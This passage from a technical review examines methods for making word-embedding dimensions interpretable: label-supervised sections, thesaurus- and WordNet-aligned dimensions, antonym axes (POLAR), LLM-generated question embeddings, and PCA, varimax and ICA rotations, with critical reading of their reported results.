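The labels came from WordStat, a text-analysis program with 45 kinds of attributes for 70,651 words. Liao and colleagues chose five that are easy to understand: Artifact, Location, Animal, Adjective and Adverb. These cover 13,337 words. The labels probably originate in WordNet, Princeton's lexical database. Provalis Research's *Wordnet based categorization dictionary*, made for WordStat, sorts 109,231 words into 44 WordNet categories and puts more than 43,000 of them in more than one, so a word can count as both an animal and an artifact.

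GloVe gives each spelling a single vector, even if it has several meanings. The sections separate those meanings. "Turkey", for example, has birds as neighbours in one section and places in another. The nearest words to "mouse" are "mice", "rat" and "rats" in the Animal section, and "keyboard", "joystick" and "buttons" in the Artifact section. "Apple" has "macintosh", "software" and "mac" as neighbours in the Artifact section. Its fruit neighbours, "mango", "cherry" and "tomato", appear in the unseen section because none of the five attributes covers food or plants.

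To test the sections on more than a few examples, Liao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each attribute from one section at a time. Every test used 400 words, half with the attribute and half without, so guessing would be correct about 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Section used | Artifact | Location | Animal | Adjective | Adverb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
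| Artifact | 77.8 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 71.2 |
| Location | 59.2 | 83.8 | 64.0 | 60.5 | 69.8 |
| Animal | 58.5 | 67.5 | 84.2 | 60.2 | 71.0 |
| Adjective | 69.8 | 70.7 | 68.2 | 82.0 | 72.5 |
| Adverb | 59.0 | 72.5 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 84.2 |
| Unseen | 54.8 | 70.0 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 68.8 |

The classifier recognises each attribute best from that attribute's own section, getting 78% to 84% of words right. This is good evidence that the labels put information about each attribute in the intended section, but even with all the dimensions of that section, the classifier gets "artifact" wrong for more than one word in five.

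The other sections also do much better than guessing, and part of that is unavoidable. If the 200 non-location words came equally from the other four attributes, a section that encoded only whether a word is an adverb would let a classifier reject the 50 adverbs and call everything else a location, for an accuracy of 62.5%. The real Adverb section reached 72.5%.

That explanation does not work for the unseen section, which should carry no information about any of the five attributes and so score about 50% in every column. It identifies locations 70% of the time, and only its 54.8% for artifacts is within the range that guessing would usually produce on 400 words. Nothing in the loss directly removes attribute information from the unseen section. The high dropout rates only discourage the classifiers from relying on that section during training. If the vectors contain the same information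 in several places, as Karwa and Singh found for sentence vectors, much of it can remain in the unseen section.

Liao and colleagues also showed that named sections can be useful. They guessed that adjectives and adverbs would matter most in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so they took the 50 dimensions with the lowest dropout rates from those two sections. A classifier using these was right 79.78% of the time, against 76.55% for GloVe vectors trained with 50 dimensions and 83.85% for the full 300. Someone using unlabelled dimensions could not have selected them this way without inspecting them first.

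But the comparison does not show that the choice of sections caused the improvement. Rothe and colleagues found that a sentiment dimension extracted from 60-dimensional word2vec vectors was less accurate than one from 400-dimensional vectors (0.57 against 0.66), so vectors trained with few dimensions are a weak baseline. Fifty dimensions from the Animal and Location sections would have been a better comparison.

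The rotation was supposed to leave similarities unchanged, and it nearly did. On MEN, a collection of word pairs rated by people for similarity, agreement with the ratings rose from 0.749 to 0.764. An exact rotation would preserve every cosine and therefore the score, so the trained $W$ is only approximately a rotation. Liao and colleagues suggest that the small gain came from the labels.

No human judges tested whether the new vectors were more interpretable. The evidence is eight lists of neighbours and the classification test, which shows that a program can recover an attribute from its section. A word intrusion test would have shown whether people can recognise anything in the individual dimensions.

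There was also no comparison with dimensions found without labels. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for sentence vectors, using sentences about food, oxygen, the sun and water. Training with the four labels separated the groups better than training without them, regardless of which classifier was used for scoring. This is to be expected because the test uses the same groups as the training, but better separation is still useful to someone interested in those four groups.

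### From yes-or-no labels to ratings

Many attributes are a matter of degree. "Justice" relates to emotion, but less than "grief" does. *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the method to ratings. It uses a database that scores 17,940 Chinese words for vision, action, social content, emotion, time and space, with each score averaged from 30 people's ratings. The word for "June" scores 6.73 out of 7 for time and 1.27 for space, while the word for "sea" scores 1.00 and 5.93.

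Their model has the same parts as before, except that it predicts a rating instead of a yes or no and has an added term that draws highly rated words together. A dimension now belongs to a section if its dropout rate is below 40%. They applied the model to vectors from eight Chinese language models, including GloVe, word2vec and large language models such as LLaMA 3. The large language models give a word a different vector in every sentence, so each word's vectors were averaged over as many as 1,000 sentences.

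They then tested how well each section predicted its own rating (the target) and the other five. With vectors from Alpaca2-7B, a large language model, the predictions had an average correlation with the human ratings of 0.827 for the target and 0.147 for the others. For word2vec, the figures were 0.736 and 0.200. GloVe was weakest, with 0.544 and 0.168, though its complete vectors reached only 0.611.

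Some of the non-target correlation comes from the ratings, not the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who collected the ratings, report in *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension* that vision correlates with action at 0.49 and with space at 0.40. With LLaMA 3, the Vision section's predictions correlated with the vision ratings at 0.90. That overlap alone would make the predictions correlate with action at roughly 0.44 and with space at roughly 0.36, and these two correlations would bring the average over the five other ratings to 0.16. The actual average was 0.22, so the section carries little information about the other ratings beyond what they share with vision.

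This looks like cleaner separation than Liao and colleagues achieved. Their unseen section on locations had an accuracy of 70% on a balanced test, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. The comparison is rough because the data and attributes differ, and because Zhang and colleagues' correlations cover the six named sections but not the remainder.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the LLaMA 3 version, removing one term of the loss at a time. Without the term on dropout rates, the target and non-target correlations were both 0.83, so every section contained everything. Without the term for predicting ratings, four of the six sections disappeared because no dimension had a low enough dropout rate. As the arithmetic above suggests, this happens because the term on dropout rates favours empty dimensions. Removing the reconstruction term hardly changed the correlations, so the prediction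 term is mainly what keeps the sections from disappearing.

Ratings for "time" can show which dimensions belong in the Time section, but not what each of them should mean. To find the "subdimensions" in the paper's title, Zhang and colleagues rotated each section to its principal axes. Of the 23 axes, they dropped three that correlated with the section's rating at less than 0.1. Language models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then named the remaining 20 using each axis's top words.

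Some names fit well. The axis named "outburst acts", in the Action section, has "cry", "weep", "shout" and "yell" near the top. Others are doubtful. "Historical change", in the Time section, has several dynasties among its top words, but also "poverty alleviation" and "Friday", while another axis, named "dynastic eras", has more dynasties. "Regional locations", in the Space section, includes "frigate" and "destroyer". These lists probably make the names look more accurate than they are, because the paper shows only eight words from each top 20, chosen for fitting the name. At this finer level, the method finds dimensions by a statistical criterion and names them afterwards, as methods without labels do, so the labels guarantee only the coarse level.

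Zhang and colleagues tested whether the subdimensions correspond to activity in people's brains. Twelve native Chinese speakers listened to 60 news stories, about five hours in all, in a brain scanner. The researchers then used each section to predict the signal at each point in the brain, and compared the results with predictions from the human ratings. The sections predicted activity in more regions than the ratings did for emotion and time, but the ratings did better for vision and action.

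The sections therefore contain information that matters when people listen to language. But each section has several numbers per word, compared with one for a rating, which may explain some of the sections' advantage for emotion and time. Different sections also predicted activity in many of the same regions, so the scans are weak evidence that the brain divides meaning the way the 20 sections do. As in the study by Liao and colleagues, nobody asked people whether they could recognise the dimensions.

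### The price of choosing the concepts first

How much work labelling takes depends on what the labels record. Rothe and colleagues found that 300 labelled words were enough for a good sentiment or concreteness dimension. With only 77, their sentiment ranking still had a correlation of 0.627 with human scores, compared with 0.654 with several large lexicons. Wang and colleagues collected six graded ratings for each of 17,940 words, with 30 people per word, which required more than 3.2 million individual scores. They paid 30 yuan for each session of about 1,000 words, or roughly 97,000 yuan in total. The effort is therefore a weak objection to labelling a single yes-or-no attribute, and thesauri or antonym lists can sometimes replace hand labelling.

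The closed list of concepts is a more serious limitation, since people leave out even obvious ones. The WordNet dictionary has categories for food and plants, but Liao and colleagues did not use them, so the fruit sense of "apple" ended up in the unseen section. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their six ratings leave out hearing and touch. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats such gaps as normal, because labels are costly and nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need.

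A longer list of attributes would also need too many dimensions. If every section needed about as many as the Adjective and Adverb sections, 300 dimensions would hold only about eleven attributes, not all 45 in WordStat. Using one dimension per attribute would save space, but a single dimension for animals could only rank words by how animal-like they are, not also show that a goose is more like a duck than like a rat.

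Correlated attributes are a problem even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. A rotation keeps the axes at right angles, but the best directions for predicting two related attributes, such as vision and action, may be less than 90 degrees apart. At least one section must then use a less predictive direction or include some of the other attribute. Rothe and colleagues assumed that sentiment, concreteness and frequency do not correlate, and warned that this might not hold for other properties.

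The remaining problem is leakage, which researchers have studied mostly in concept-based models. Such a model first predicts a set of labelled concepts, then uses those predictions to reach its final answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage between concepts as information about one concept in the representation of another, beyond what their labels share. The paper traces leakage partly to incomplete lists of concepts and to representations with more capacity than the concept needs. Both conditions apply to the word vectors of Liao and colleagues. A section with more than 20 dimensions has far more capacity than a yes-or-no attribute requires, and the reconstruction term encourages it to store anything that helps rebuild the words in question.

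*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes two requirements for a representation. It is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. High accuracy in predicting an attribute from its section is evidence that the section is close to sufficient. To have a known meaning, the section must also be close to minimal, and labels do much less to ensure that.

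Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. A model whose list of concepts lacks "scales" will have trouble recognising reptiles unless information about scales gets through another way. For word vectors, this is a good reason to have an unseen section for missing concepts such as food, but not to let that section contain information about locations, which already have their own section.

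Information about an attribute that lies outside its section is a problem for someone who wants to remove the attribute by deleting that section, but not for someone looking for the animal neighbours of "turkey". Dufter and Schütze used labelled words to find a gender dimension, deleted it and compared the names of occupations with "man" and "woman". Before the deletion, the occupation that leaned most towards "woman" was "actress", with cosines of 0.46 to "woman" and 0.23 to "man". Afterwards it was "lawyer", with 0.27 and 0.16. The largest gap in favour of "woman" had shrunk by about half, so a good part of the gender information remained in dimensions not labelled for gender.

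## The case for ready-made word lists and machine-written questions

Liao and colleagues took their labels from an existing program instead of labelling words themselves. People have already sorted most common words by meaning, in thesauri, lexical databases and lists of antonyms. As a middle position, researchers can therefore fix the concepts before training but take them from an existing list. Some researchers now have language models write the concepts as yes-or-no questions and answer them.

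When the word lists come from an existing thesaurus, the dimensions have names from the start, as they do with newly hand-labelled words, and covering hundreds of concepts takes little more work than covering six. But a thesaurus is itself a set of human labels, so using one saves labour without removing people's influence on the dimensions.

### One thesaurus concept for each dimension

In *Imparting interpretability to word embeddings while preserving semantic structure* (2020), Şenel, Utlu and colleagues gave each dimension of a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding its own concept from Roget's Thesaurus. The thesaurus arranges words in a tree, from broad classes down to narrow categories. A program split every branch with more than 452 words, then discarded the smallest groups and a few made up of rare words until 300 were left, including Warfare, Food, Teaching and Paternity.

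Şenel and colleagues added a second cost to GloVe's usual one for every word on a concept's list. If $x$ is the word's value on the concept's dimension, the cost is $k\,g(x)$, with

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^{-2x} & x<0.5\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{4ex} & x\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

The function is 3.69 at $x=-1$, 0.5 at 0, 0.18 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 2. Training therefore reduces it a lot by moving a listed word out of the negative values, but very little by raising a value that is already high. The weight $k$ was 0.1.

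The lists cover 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary, and the new loss term acts directly on fewer than 0.05% of the numbers in the embedding. Unlisted words are also affected, because the original GloVe loss still applies and moves words that appear in similar contexts to the listed ones along with them. "Army", "soldiers", "insurgency" and "Luftwaffe" were not on the Warfare list, but all ended up near the top of that dimension.

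Ambiguous words can bring unrelated words into a dimension. The top words for the Taste dimension include "polish", "classical" and "aesthetic", but also "Warsaw" and "Kraków", because "polish" and "Polish" share one vector. Şenel and colleagues found this example by looking for bad dimensions, and say that most of the dimensions they inspected were much clearer.

They measured interpretability with a looser version of the category score that Şenel and colleagues had introduced in 2018. A dimension can now score 100 if five words from one category are among its top 25, rather than having to match the whole category. This is why ordinary GloVe scores 29 here but scored only 12 before. The table also includes a simpler method that averages the GloVe vectors of the words on each list and projects every word onto the 300 averages.

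| Measure | GloVe | GloVe with added cost | Projection onto list averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category score, at least 5 words | 29.2 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| Category score, at least 10 words | 19.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 |
| Word similarity (correlation with people) | 0.552 | 0.579 | 0.252 |
| Semantic analogies (% correct) | 78.9 | 80.0 | 12.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (% correct) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 77.3 |

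The simple projection is at least as interpretable, so the dimensions can be readable without the added loss term. The advantage of the loss term is that it leaves the rest of the embedding intact. Averages over long word lists probably resemble one another. If so, the 300 projected dimensions repeat much of the same information and lose the rest.

The gain in sentiment classification seems to come largely from an unusually poor baseline. Ordinary GloVe scored 72.6% with 300 dimensions, but 76.1% with 200 and 77.6% with 400, both within a point of the modified version.

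Şenel and colleagues also ran a word intrusion test, in which five people answered one question for every dimension of both embeddings. On average, they found the intruder 28% of the time for GloVe and 71% for the modified vectors (individual scores ranged from 57% to 81%), compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that people can recognise most of the modifiedVectors' dimensions, and the result doesn't depend on the overlap between Roget's concepts and the categories used for the other score.

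The concepts come from Roget and later editors of his thesaurus, and Şenel and colleagues kept only those within the size limits they chose. Each of the roughly 33,000 word-concept pairings is an attribute label by the definition used here. The method therefore still relies on labelling, but the thesaurus editors have already done it. This works well for English, but less well for a language or specialist field without a good thesaurus.

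### Two concepts for each dimension

The method above uses only the positive end of each dimension. *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts* (Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues, 2022) also uses the negative end. Its method, BiImp, adds a similar term to the word2vec training objective. The term pushes words from one list toward the positive end of a dimension and words from another list toward the negative end, so 300 dimensions can represent 600 concepts. The lists came from WordNet, and a program paired them at random, drawing again if two lists shared a word.

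How much this lowers performance depends on the weight of the added term. The table shows a version in which one dimension holds "male" and "female" and the other 299 hold WordNet concepts. The similarity figures are correlations multiplied by 100. In a syntactic analogy, the task is to find, for example, the word that is to "walk" as "running" is to "run".

| Weight | Category score, positive end | Category score, negative end | Word similarity | Syntactic analogies (%) |
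|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word2vec) | 12.8 | 12.9 | 60.7 | 67.6 |
| 0.1 | 36.9 | 38.5 | 60.6 | 66.6 |
| 0.2 | 41.2 | 44.8 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| 1 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 48.9 | 45.6 |

At a weight of 0.1, interpretability nearly triples with almost no loss in performance. At a weight of 1, it rises further, but the embedding loses a third of its accuracy on syntactic analogies. The paper's claim that BiImp does not sacrifice performance is therefore true only at the lower weights. Its main comparison of task scores averages over weights from 0.025 to 0.2, so it excludes the most interpretable vectors.

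Using both ends also makes each concept somewhat less distinct. The 2020 method scored 57.5 at the positive end and 11.4 at the unused negative end. BiImp, at a weight of 0.2 and without the gender dimension, scored 42.0 at the positive end and 46.8 at the negative end. Someone who needs 600 concepts may well accept this loss. The people who built WordNet chose its concepts and assigned words to them, as people also did for the thesaurus.

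### Axes between opposites

A person who wants an axis for only one concept may not need a word list, because two seed words, one for each end of a scale, are enough to define the axis.

The four words from the first example show how this works. After the rotation, and with every vector scaled to length one, "elephant" is at (0, 1), "mouse" at (1, 0), "truck" at (−1, 0) and "bicycle" at (0, −1). To get an axis for size, subtract "mouse" from "elephant", which gives (−1, 1), a vector of length 1.41. A word's position on the axis is its dot product with this difference, divided by 1.41:

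$$\text{truck: }\frac{(-1)(-1)+(0)(1)}{1.41}=0.71\qquad \text{bicycle: }\frac{(0)(-1)+(-1)(1)}{1.41}=-0.71$$

The axis correctly places the truck at the large end and the bicycle at the small end, though nobody labelled either of them.

Real vectors for "elephant" and "mouse" differ in much more than size, and all of those differences affect the axis. Using several pairs can help. Şenel and colleagues describe a method by Bolukbasi and colleagues that takes ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "girl" and "boy", and finds the main direction along which their differences vary. That direction accounts for about 60% of the variance. Longer lists can be better still. BiImp's gender dimension agreed more closely with people's ratings of gender stereotypes about occupations than the difference between "she" and "he" did.

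Another remedy is to bring back human labels. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Katrin Erk and Marianna Apidianaki (2024) combine seed words with people's ratings of where things fall on the scale. They tested properties of objects, such as size and danger, and of style, such as formality. Adding the ratings made the axes predict these properties markedly better, especially where seed words alone worked badly. Seed words can therefore save the work of collecting ratings for some concepts but not for others.

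*The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) replaced every dimension of an embedding with an axis between two words with opposite meanings. The researchers borrowed the idea from the semantic differential, a psychological questionnaire in which people place a word such as "love" on scales like "mind" to "heart". They took their 1,468 antonym pairs from two existing datasets.

POLAR does not project a word onto each axis separately, as in the calculation above. It looks for a set of values that rebuild the word's vector when multiplied by the axes and added together. If the rows of $D$ are the differences between the opposites and $w$ is the word's vector, the new vector $e$ is

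$$e=(D^T)^{+}w$$

where the plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse, a generalised form of matrix inversion.

As a result, a word's value on one axis depends on which other axes are in the set. Suppose the size axis is (−1, 1) and a second axis, for animal versus vehicle, is "elephant" minus "truck", or (1, 1). "Bicycle" is then −0.5 times the first axis plus −0.5 times the second, so its value for size is −0.5. If the second axis is "elephant" minus "bicycle" instead, or (0, 2), "bicycle" is −0.5 times that axis alone, and its value for size becomes 0, although neither its vector nor the size axis has changed. So a POLAR value for "hot–cold" does not simply measure how hot a word is.

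With 1,468 axes and 300 original dimensions, infinitely many sets of values would rebuild each vector, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. The calculation becomes unstable when the number of axes is close to 300, and Mathew and colleagues left that range out of their experiments.

The new vectors kept most of the original vectors' usefulness. On eight tests of classification and analogy, their scores stayed within 5% of the originals. On word similarity, scores fell by up to 13% for word2vec but rose on most datasets for GloVe.

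To test POLAR's interpretability, Mathew and colleagues showed three people 100 words. Each word came with the five axes on which POLAR gave it the most extreme values and five drawn from the lower half of the same ranking. The judges picked the five that best described the word. Their most popular choice was one of POLAR's five 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their two most popular choices were both among POLAR's five 67% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. Agreement with POLAR was weaker beyond the top two choices, but the judges also disagreed with one another, sharing only 2.4 of their five choices on average.

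This test shows that the strongest axes often suit a word, but it does not show that an axis keeps one meaning across the vocabulary. The top axes for "phone" include "mobile–stationary" and "ear–eye", which make sense, but also "fix–science" and "solo–symphonic". The last two axes have ordinary English words at both ends, but it is hard to tell what the scale between them measures.

Şenel and colleagues scored a 500-axis version of POLAR with their category measure and got 23.9 and 20.8 for the two ends of the axes. These are roughly half of BiImp's scores when its weight is 0.2. They concluded that arbitrary pairs of concepts work better than opposites. But BiImp also uses dozens of words per concept and changes the training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using opposites.

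POLAR needs far fewer labels than a thesaurus method, since two words define each axis and nobody has to label the other words. Whoever compiled the antonyms still chooses the concepts. Mathew and colleagues say that selecting relevant opposites is critical. For "unlock", POLAR's top five axes did not include the judges' favourites, "fee–freebie" and "power–weakness".

### Dimensions that are answers to questions

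Language models can now supply both the concepts and the labels. In a question-answering embedding, each dimension corresponds to a question such as "Does the input mention time?", and its value is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Researchers have built these embeddings for passages of text, but one could ask similar questions about single words.

In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) predicted brain activity in three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions after being prompted to draw on neuroscience and examples from the stories. Two smaller language models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, then answered the questions for every run of ten words, and a linear regression predicted the brain signal from the answers.

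The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the recordings. That was 26% better than an older interpretable set of 985 word statistics and 5% better than BERT, but 7% worse than the best LLaMA vectors. Benara and colleagues then selected the most useful questions. For one listener, 29 questions outperformed all 985 word statistics (0.122 versus 0.118). They include "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" and "Does the sentence describe a physical action?"

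Nobody labelled texts by hand for this, and GPT-4 proposed the questions, but the researchers wrote its prompts and used human brain recordings to decide which questions to keep. The 29 questions are therefore fitted to the brain-recording task, and someone sorting legal documents would need different ones.

Asking a language model 674 questions about every passage takes a lot of computation, so Benara and colleagues trained a smaller network to give all the answers at once. It matched the language model's answers 88.5% of the time, but its answers predicted brain activity almost as well. Errors in individual answers tend to cancel out when a prediction combines many answers. A good task score is therefore weak evidence that any one dimension measures the property its question describes.

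Later work takes the topics from the texts themselves. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2025), by Sun and colleagues, groups texts into clusters and has a language model write questions that separate one cluster from the others. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), by Oda, Chuang and colleagues, extends this to four levels. They divided 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters and repeatedly split each cluster into five. At each level, they gave GPT-4o mini texts from inside and outside a cluster and had it write ten questions whose answers should be yes for the texts inside and no for those outside. After they removed near-duplicates, 213 questions remained at the top level and 13,914 at the bottom.

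This is close to finding factors first and naming them afterwards, as is also done when language models name the features of sparse autoencoders. The clusters determine the topics, and the language model turns them into questions. It then answers each question for 100 texts, and a regression model learns to predict the answers from ordinary text vectors. The procedure resembles training on human attribute labels, except that a language model provides the labels.

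Thousands of clear questions can still be too many to read. Oda and colleagues measure this burden by counting, for example, how many questions get a yes for both of two similar texts. They reduce it by replacing each detailed question with a broader one from the level above. "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" The 3,462 questions of the third level best balanced this burden against task scores, which were only slightly below those of the fourth level. But the replacements are not always accurate. For many pairs of levels, a language model judged that a little over two-thirds of the detailed questions implied the broader ones.

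The values can also mislead a reader. Task performance was best when the program recorded a "yes" whenever the model gave that answer a probability above 0.3, so a dimension can have the value 1 even when the model gave "no" a higher probability. Oda and colleagues warn that people may disagree with such answers, but they inspected only a sample of the questions and did not run a full human evaluation.

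## The case for statistical independence

Anyone who compiles a word list, picks antonyms or prompts a language model for questions decides beforehand what the dimensions will be about. Other researchers think this is unnecessary, because the vectors already contain meaningful axes, which training leaves at an arbitrary angle to the dimensions. If they are right, a program only has to rotate the vectors until the axes line up with the dimensions, and a reader can then name each dimension from its top words.

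Rotating the axes leaves the cosines between words unchanged, so choosing an interpretable rotation requires another criterion. One clue is that most concepts apply to few words. An axis that followed "animal" would put most of the vocabulary near zero and a small group far out, while an axis that mixed dozens of such concepts would spread the words in something closer to a bell curve. Factor rotation and independent component analysis use this clue, but principal component analysis, the simplest way to choose axes, does not.

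### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average vector from every word's vector and finds the direction along which the words vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on until it has as many axes as the embedding has dimensions. The words' values on different axes are uncorrelated. Zobnin used a closely related procedure and found that the leading axes were much the same in two training runs.

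Axes can be reproducible without being meaningful, though. In the four-word example, the words vary equally in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish the columns for "animal" and "size" from the rotated ones. In real vectors, the direction of greatest variation tends to reflect a broad property of words. Musil and Mareček give verbs versus nouns as a typical first component, and *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) reports that the top few axes encode word frequency. Musil and Mareček think that most of the remaining axes are uninterpretable noise, because PCA concentrates as much information as possible in the first few.

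### Factor rotation

Psychologists faced the same problem with questionnaires in the 1930s. They could reduce the answers to a few factors, but often could not make sense of the factors until they rotated them. *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) gives an example with six questions. Three ask students how well prepared they feel to solve engineering problems, and three ask how interesting they find engineering. Before rotation, all six questions had values between 0.63 and 0.80 on factor 1, so that factor did not distinguish the two topics. After rotation, the factors were easy to name because each matched one topic. The problem-solving questions had values of 0.83 to 0.89 on factor 1 and about 0.15 on factor 2, and the questions about interest had the reverse pattern.

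The most popular rule for choosing the rotation is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. If the columns are uncorrelated and have the same scale, varimax looks for the rotation that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all the values:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} y_{ij}^4$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the value of word $i$ on dimension $j$. A rotation can't change the sum of the squares, so it can raise the sum of the fourth powers only by concentrating each word's values in fewer dimensions. A word with the values 1 and 1 contributes 2 to the sum of the fourth powers, but it contributes 4 if a rotation changes those values to 1.41 and 0.

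Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that one rotation can be the right one if the data are not bell-shaped. Statisticians had long objected that no rotation can be right when every rotation fits the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng applied PCA to 300,000 New York Times articles, recording which of 102,660 words each article contained. Plotted on pairs of principal components, the articles formed long streaks from the centre at odd angles to the axes. Varimax turned the axes to lie along the streaks. The streaks were in the data before anyone chose a rotation, which is good evidence that varimax does more than simplify the numbers.

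Park and colleagues trained 300-dimensional word2vec and GloVe vectors on the English Wikipedia and rotated them with varimax and three related rules. The rules differ in how they balance keeping few large values for each word against keeping few on each dimension. The researchers scored the result by the ratio of intruder distance to the distance among the top five words. For word2vec, the ratio rose from 1.26 to 1.48 with varimax and to 1.60 with parsimax, the best of the other rules. For GloVe, varimax was best and raised the ratio from 1.10 to 1.29. A rule based only on keeping few large values on each dimension hardly helped.

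The top words of five randomly chosen dimensions illustrate the change. Before rotation, one dimension had "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic" at the top. After rotation, one had "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet", another had American places such as Ohio and Maryland, and a third had "that", "which", "when", "where" and "but". No human judges took part, so the only other evidence is a ratio computed from the same vectors.

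The two ends of a rotated dimension were seldom equally clear. With parsimax, the ratios for the two ends had a correlation of −0.73, and the end with the larger values was usually clearer. When Park and colleagues scored only that end, the average ratio rose from 1.60 to 2.44. A few dimensions had related words at both ends. One ran from "depends", "depend" and "rely" to "on", "upon" and "onto", words that people use next to each other.

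Park and colleagues also tried oblique rotations, which need not keep the axes at right angles. With varimax, this lowered the ratio for word2vec from 1.48 to 1.40. It also changed the cosines between word vectors. Accuracy on syntactic analogies fell from 65% to 62% as a result, but agreement with human similarity ratings improved. Ordinary rotations preserve cosines, so they left both scores unchanged.

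### Independent component analysis

Engineers developed independent component analysis (ICA) to separate mixed signals, such as the voices in a recording of several people talking at once. Applied to word vectors, it treats each dimension as a microphone that picks up a mixture of factors, and tries to recover the factors. It has three steps:

1. Centre the vectors by subtracting the average, so that every dimension has a mean of 0.
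2. Whiten them. Turn them to their principal axes and divide the values on each axis by their standard deviation, so that all axes are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.
3. Rotate the whitened vectors until the values on each axis are as far as possible from a bell curve, also called a Gaussian or normal distribution.

The second step stretches the space and so changes the similarities between words. In tests by Yamagiwa and colleagues, whitening lowered average accuracy on analogies from 62% to 54% (counting an answer as correct if it was among the ten nearest words). Applying the rotation from step 3 to the principal components without rescaling them keeps the original similarities, but the axes are no longer meant to be independent.

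After whitening, every rotation leaves the axes uncorrelated with a variance of 1, so variances and correlations can't help choose a rotation. The third step relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. A calculation with two independent factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, shows this exactly. The excess kurtosis of a factor, written $\kappa$, is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a bell curve and positive if the tails are heavier, meaning a few values lie unusually far from the mean.

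Suppose both factors have the same $\kappa$, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The first new axis is $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$, and its average fourth power is

$$\frac{E(s_1^4)+6\,E(s_1^2)\,E(s_2^2)+E(s_2^4)}{4}=\frac{(\kappa+3)+6+(\kappa+3)}{4}=\frac{\kappa}{2}+3$$

where $E$ stands for the average. Terms with odd powers drop out because each factor averages zero. Subtracting 3 leaves an excess kurtosis of $\kappa/2$, exactly half of the original, and the second new axis gives the same result. At any other angle $\theta$, the excess kurtosis is $\kappa(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$. That is 87.5% of the original at 15 degrees and 62.5% at 30 degrees, so a program that turns the axes to make the values less bell-shaped will end up back at the original factors. If the factors are themselves bell-shaped, $\kappa$ is 0 at every angle and kurtosis gives the program nothing to go on.

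For the four words, the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 have an average fourth power of 1, and so an excess kurtosis of −2. The rotated values 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0 have an average fourth power of 2, and so an excess kurtosis of −1. ICA selects the columns for "animal" and "size" because −2 is further from zero. Varimax selects the meaningless rotated columns because it maximizes the fourth powers.

This disagreement arises because two of the four words are animals, a much larger share than in a real vocabulary. If a concept is true of one word in fifty, a dimension that marks it with a yes or no has an excess kurtosis of about +45. Mixing it equally with another such concept reduces this to 22.5, so varimax and ICA would both keep the two concepts on separate dimensions. Real vectors resemble this one-in-fifty case. When Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to English fastText vectors, the median excess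 kurtosis of the 300 axes was 30.

The usual program, FastICA, averages the function $\log\cosh$ of the values on an axis, rather than using kurtosis directly, and measures how far the result is from the 0.375 expected of a bell curve. This function grows much more slowly than the fourth power in kurtosis, so a few extreme words have less influence on the axis's final direction. FastICA starts from random directions, and its components differ slightly from run to run.

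### Readable components

Musil and Mareček trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors on a corpus of mostly news and parliamentary proceedings, then used ICA to extract 512 components from them. In their two-direction word intrusion test, three human judges found the intruder in an average of 42% of the questions for the ICA components and 31% for the raw word2vec dimensions. The practical maximum is about 50%, so this is a big difference.

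Agreement among the judges is more informative. For ICA, all three picked the intruder in 190 of the 1,024 questions and the same wrong word in 82. For the raw dimensions, they agreed on the intruder only 90 times and on a wrong word 120 times. So when the judges agreed on a pattern in a raw dimension, it was usually not the one that had grouped the words.

The language models gave similar results. GPT-3.5 passed 467 of the 1,024 tests for ICA, 292 for the raw dimensions and 274 for PCA, so by this measure PCA did not improve on the raw dimensions. GPT-4, in a more limited trial, passed 524 for ICA and 273 for the raw dimensions. The ICA figure is slightly more than half the tests, which suggests that some components are meaningful in both directions.

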